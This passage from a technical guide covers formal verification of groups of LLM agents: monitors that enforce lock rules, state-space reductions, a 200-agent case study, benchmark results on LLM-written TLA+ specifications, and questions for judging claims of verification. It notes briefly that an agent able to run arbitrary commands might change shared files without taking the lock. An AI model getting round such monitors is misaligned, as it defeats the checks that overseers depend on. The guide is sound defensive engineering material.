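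Monitors can also enforce the contracts that a proof depends on. In the lock example, a monitor can refuse any request to take a held lock or to release another agent's lock. It must also reject edits from agents that don't hold the lock, because otherwise an agent could edit without taking it. If the monitor enforces all these rules, every agent satisfies the assumption A, whatever its language model outputs, and the search over n + 1 joint states applies to the running system.

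## Choosing methods and judging a claim of verification

Each method suits a particular kind of question, so an engineer should decide what they need to know before choosing one. The table lists the decisions in order.

| Decision | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What do we need to know? | Whether something can ever happen | Verify exhaustively, starting with decision 2 |
| | How often it happens | Statistical model checking |
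| | What share of the agents it affects | Mean-field approximation if every role has many agents, otherwise simulation |
| 2. Is the number of agents fixed? | No, or it is fixed but very large | Parameterised verification |
| | Yes | Go to decision 3 |
| 3. Are agents interchangeable, at least within each role? | Yes | Symmetry reduction, then decision 4 |
| | No | Go to decision 4 |
| 4. Are many of their steps independent? | Yes | Partial-order reduction |
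| | No | Go to decision 5 |
| 5. Is the model still too large? | Yes | Assume-guarantee reasoning, or else sampling and monitoring |

The first decision matters most. Thousands of sampled runs without a failure can't prove that two agents never hold the same lock at the same time, and a proof that a queue can overflow doesn't show how often it will.

The benefit of partial-order reduction is hard to predict. Miller, Donaldson and Calder note in *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking* that it gives no improvement if all actions depend on one another, but that in some other systems it turns exponential growth into polynomial growth. As with decision diagrams, a trial with a few agents is a quick way to find out how much it helps.

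### Combining reductions

An engineer can often combine symmetry reduction, which merges joint states that differ only in the agents' names, with partial-order reduction, which skips redundant orderings. Emerson, Jha and Peled proved in *Combining Partial Order and Symmetry Reductions* that this combination is sound. The main part of their proof shows that steps that are independent in the original model are also independent in the quotient model. The checker therefore doesn't have to build the quotient model first. It can take a representative, follow only the steps in its ample set, and replace each resulting joint state with that state's representative.

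The restrictions of both methods still apply, so the property must treat the agents alike and may not use "next". The condition on loops now applies to the representatives. A run can return to the same representative with the agents' names swapped, which closes a loop in the quotient model but not in the original.

In the lock example with ten agents, the search visits 30 joint states with partial-order reduction alone, 21 with symmetry reduction alone, and 12 with both.

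The proof by Emerson and colleagues assumes that each orbit has a single representative. In *Partial order reduction and symmetry with multiple representatives*, Bosnacki and Scheffer consider tools that allow several representatives per orbit, which a program can usually find by sorting.

Combining symmetry reduction with partial-order reduction is harder for checkers that don't store the joint states they have visited, such as those that use dynamic partial-order reduction. *Spore* (Kokologiannakis, Marmanis and Vafeiadis, 2024) presented the first checker of this kind that combines both without missing or repeating any case. In one of its examples, adapted here to agents, five identical agents each take the next number from a shared counter and then write to the file with that number. Their ten steps can happen in 113,400 orders. Symmetry reduction leaves 945 of these, partial-order reduction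 leaves 120, and using both leaves one.

Kokologiannakis and colleagues also show that naively combining the dynamic method with symmetry reduction can miss runs. The dynamic method finds some runs only by going back from an earlier run, which symmetry reduction may already have discarded as a duplicate. An engineer should therefore use both reductions together only in a tool designed to combine them.

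Partial-order reduction does not combine well with sampling. The reduced model leaves out orderings that the real agents might follow often, so its runs can't be used to estimate how often something happens.

### A case with 200 agents

Suppose a company runs 180 coding agents, 15 reviewers and 5 mergers, which add approved changes to the main code. Each agent has six local states. A coding agent, for example, can be idle, editing, testing, waiting for review, revising or waiting for a merge. Not counting any state the agents share, the system has up to 6²⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10¹⁵⁵) joint states.

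If the model lets the language model choose freely, agents with the same role are interchangeable, so the checker can record just how many agents of each role are in each local state. This leaves about 1.7 billion possibilities for the coding agents, 15,504 for the reviewers and 252 for the mergers. Together they make 6.7 × 10¹⁵ joint states, which is still too many to search.

Capped counts from parameterised verification help here even though the number of agents is fixed. The three roles have 18 local states in total. If the checker records only whether each local state contains zero, one, or more than one agent, there are at most 3¹⁸ joint states, or about 387 million.

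The five mergers have 252 possible exact counts, fewer than the bound of 3⁶ = 729 for capped counts. Counting the mergers exactly and capping the other counts reduces the maximum to 134 million. The table is again based on an assumed speed of a million joint states per second for the checker.

| What the model records | Joint states, at most | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately | 4 × 10¹⁵⁵ | 10¹⁴² years |
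| Exact counts for each role | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 212 years |
| Capped counts for each role | 387 million | 6 minutes |
| Exact counts for mergers, capped counts for the rest | 134 million | 2 minutes |

Anything the agents share multiplies these figures. A lock that is either free or held only doubles them, but a queue that lists every waiting change by name would make the search infeasible again.

Capped counts can also cause false alarms. Suppose a coding agent may enter the test environment only if fewer than three others are inside. The capped model can't distinguish two agents from three, so it has to let another one enter in either case. The checker would then report a fourth agent in the environment, which the real rule prevents. The engineer can fix this by raising the cap for that local state to "four or more". The maximum number of joint states then grows from 134 million to 223 million,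 which still takes under four minutes to search. A successful proof would also cover larger numbers of coding agents and reviewers, so the company could add a 181st coding agent without repeating the proof.

Some properties can be verified with a much smaller model. To verify that no two mergers write to the main code at once, we can leave out the other 195 agents and let approved changes arrive at any time. The five mergers then have at most 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of states, and the lock doubles that to 15,552. The result holds for the whole system as long as no coding agent or reviewer can change the lock.

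To verify that no change reaches the main code without approval, the engineer needs a model that identifies individual changes, not one that only counts agents. If the rules treat all changes alike, the engineer can add one arbitrary change to the model and follow it, as in the earlier invoice example.

Other questions about this system need different methods:

- **What share of the coding agents are waiting for review?** Mean-field equations can estimate this, but they are less reliable for the smaller roles. Random fluctuations are on the order of 1/√n, which is 0.07 for the coding agents, 0.26 for the reviewers and 0.45 for the mergers. It would be safer to simulate the reviewers and mergers individually.
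- **How often does a change wait more than a day?** By the earlier formula, 738 sampled runs give an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence. Simulated runs are cheap, but the engineer first has to measure how often the real agents make each choice.
- **Do the reviewers approve only correct code?** No search of this model can answer that, because it allows both verdicts for every change. The company could instead give the reviewers changes with known faults and count how many they catch.

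### When the specification is wrong

A correct search is of little use if the model of the system or the property being checked doesn't match what the engineer intended, a particular concern when a language model writes them. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in verifying AI agents. They cite the planning benchmark mentioned earlier, on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning.

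That evidence is old and narrow. The benchmark, *Planetarium* (2024), covers three simple domains, including stacking blocks, and the lower figure is for GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low", which in their scheme means the true figure is probably quite different.

Newer results depend heavily on how much the language model has to write. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models from 2025 on 90 goals for video-game testing, and 92% to 96% of the answers were correct. This task was easier because the language models wrote only the goals, and the researchers supplied the rest of the formal model. Half of the goals could not be expressed in that formal model, and the correct answer was to say so. Each language model still wrote a formal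 goal for two to four of those 45. Such errors are dangerous because a planner or checker will accept the goal and work on the wrong problem.

Writing a whole model is much harder. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models descriptions of 100 systems and ran the results through TLC. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but passed TLC's check only 16% of the time. Its pass rate rose to 26% when the prompt included the names that the check expected, so some of the failures were due only to mismatched names.

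Three leading language models made 300 attempts in total, and 30 passed, but 18 of those passes were not meaningful. In nine, the system never left its initial state, and another nine checked only that variables had the right type of value. The remaining 12 meaningful passes were 4% of all attempts. The benchmark's stricter figure of 1.7% is hard to interpret. Its test replaces the checked property with "true" and counts a pass as meaningful only if the check then fails, but "true" can't be violated.

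*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, with 8.6% of specifications correct under the best of four prompting methods. This is an average over 25 downloadable models, many of them small, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

A specification can also pass every check yet describe a different system from the one that is running. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by recording what a real system does and checking whether the specification allows the same behavior. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) reports that leading language models score close to 100% for syntax on this benchmark but average about 46% for agreement with the real system. When asked to specify one implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement,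 a language model essentially reproduced the textbook version.

Dubray also had four Claude models describe a simple lock from an operating system. All four descriptions passed the syntax check, the model checker and a test of mutual exclusion. But when Dubray compared them with 28 recorded steps of the real lock, the descriptions matched 25, 14, 14 and 6 steps. The one that matched six never left its initial state. It satisfied mutual exclusion because nothing ever took the lock, and it matched six steps because those steps left the state unchanged.

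The format made a large difference. With a simpler one, all 40 of the language models' descriptions of two small systems passed every test, but none of their 20 first attempts at describing Raft did. So current language models can describe a small lock accurately, but a person still needs to check their description of a complicated protocol.

Some of these errors are easy to catch. The engineer can look at how many joint states the checker reached, since a very small number suggests that the agents in the model can do very little. They can also compare the model with logs from the real system, or insert a known fault. For example, splitting the lock's "check and take" step in two should produce a counterexample. If it doesn't, the model or the property is wrong.

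### Checking someone else's claim

When someone claims to have verified a group of AI agents, a few questions are enough to find out what the claim covers. The table lists the answers for TraceFix, whose limits Xia and colleagues state openly.

| Question | Answer for TraceFix |
|---|---|
| What is the largest group covered? | Seven agents |
| What limits did the search have? | By default, three messages waiting in each channel |
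| Which properties did the checker test? | Safety properties of locks and messages, including deadlock, but no liveness properties |
| What does the model leave out? | What the work contains and whether it is any good |
| What holds the running agents to the model? | A monitor that checks each message and lock request, but not their order |
| What happens if the language model changes? | The proof still applies, but the agents may follow the protocol less well |

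A claim that a system is verified for any number of agents should come with the method that supports it. If that method is a cutoff, the claim also needs the cutoff theorem and evidence that these agents meet its conditions.

**Limits on the search.** A claim of verification is stronger if the checker reports an error when a queue exceeds its limit, as in TraceFix. If the model silently drops the extra messages instead, the real system may behave in ways the checker never examined. Some searches also limit the length of a run. A search limited to 50 steps would have missed the deadlock in the survey-paper task, which took 97 steps to appear. If a search ran out of time before finding a violation, it proves nothing about the joint states it didn't reach.

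A reviewer can check what the model omits by asking for a list of everything the real agents share, including files, accounts, chat channels and usage limits, and comparing it with the model. Agents can interfere with one another through anything the model leaves out. An agent that can run arbitrary commands needs extra attention because it may be able to change a file without using the tool that locks it.

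A claim of verification should identify the software that blocks actions the model forbids, since instructions in a prompt are not enough to enforce those limits. The most direct test is to attempt a forbidden action in a copy of the deployed system and see whether anything blocks it.

A proof that covers every choice the language model could make still holds when the language model is replaced, but the engineer has to measure failure rates, approval probabilities and correlations between errors again. A new tool or permission can also invalidate the proof, because it may allow steps that the formal model doesn't include. A useful claim of verification therefore includes the versions of the language model, prompts and tools it covers, and the changes that require a new check.
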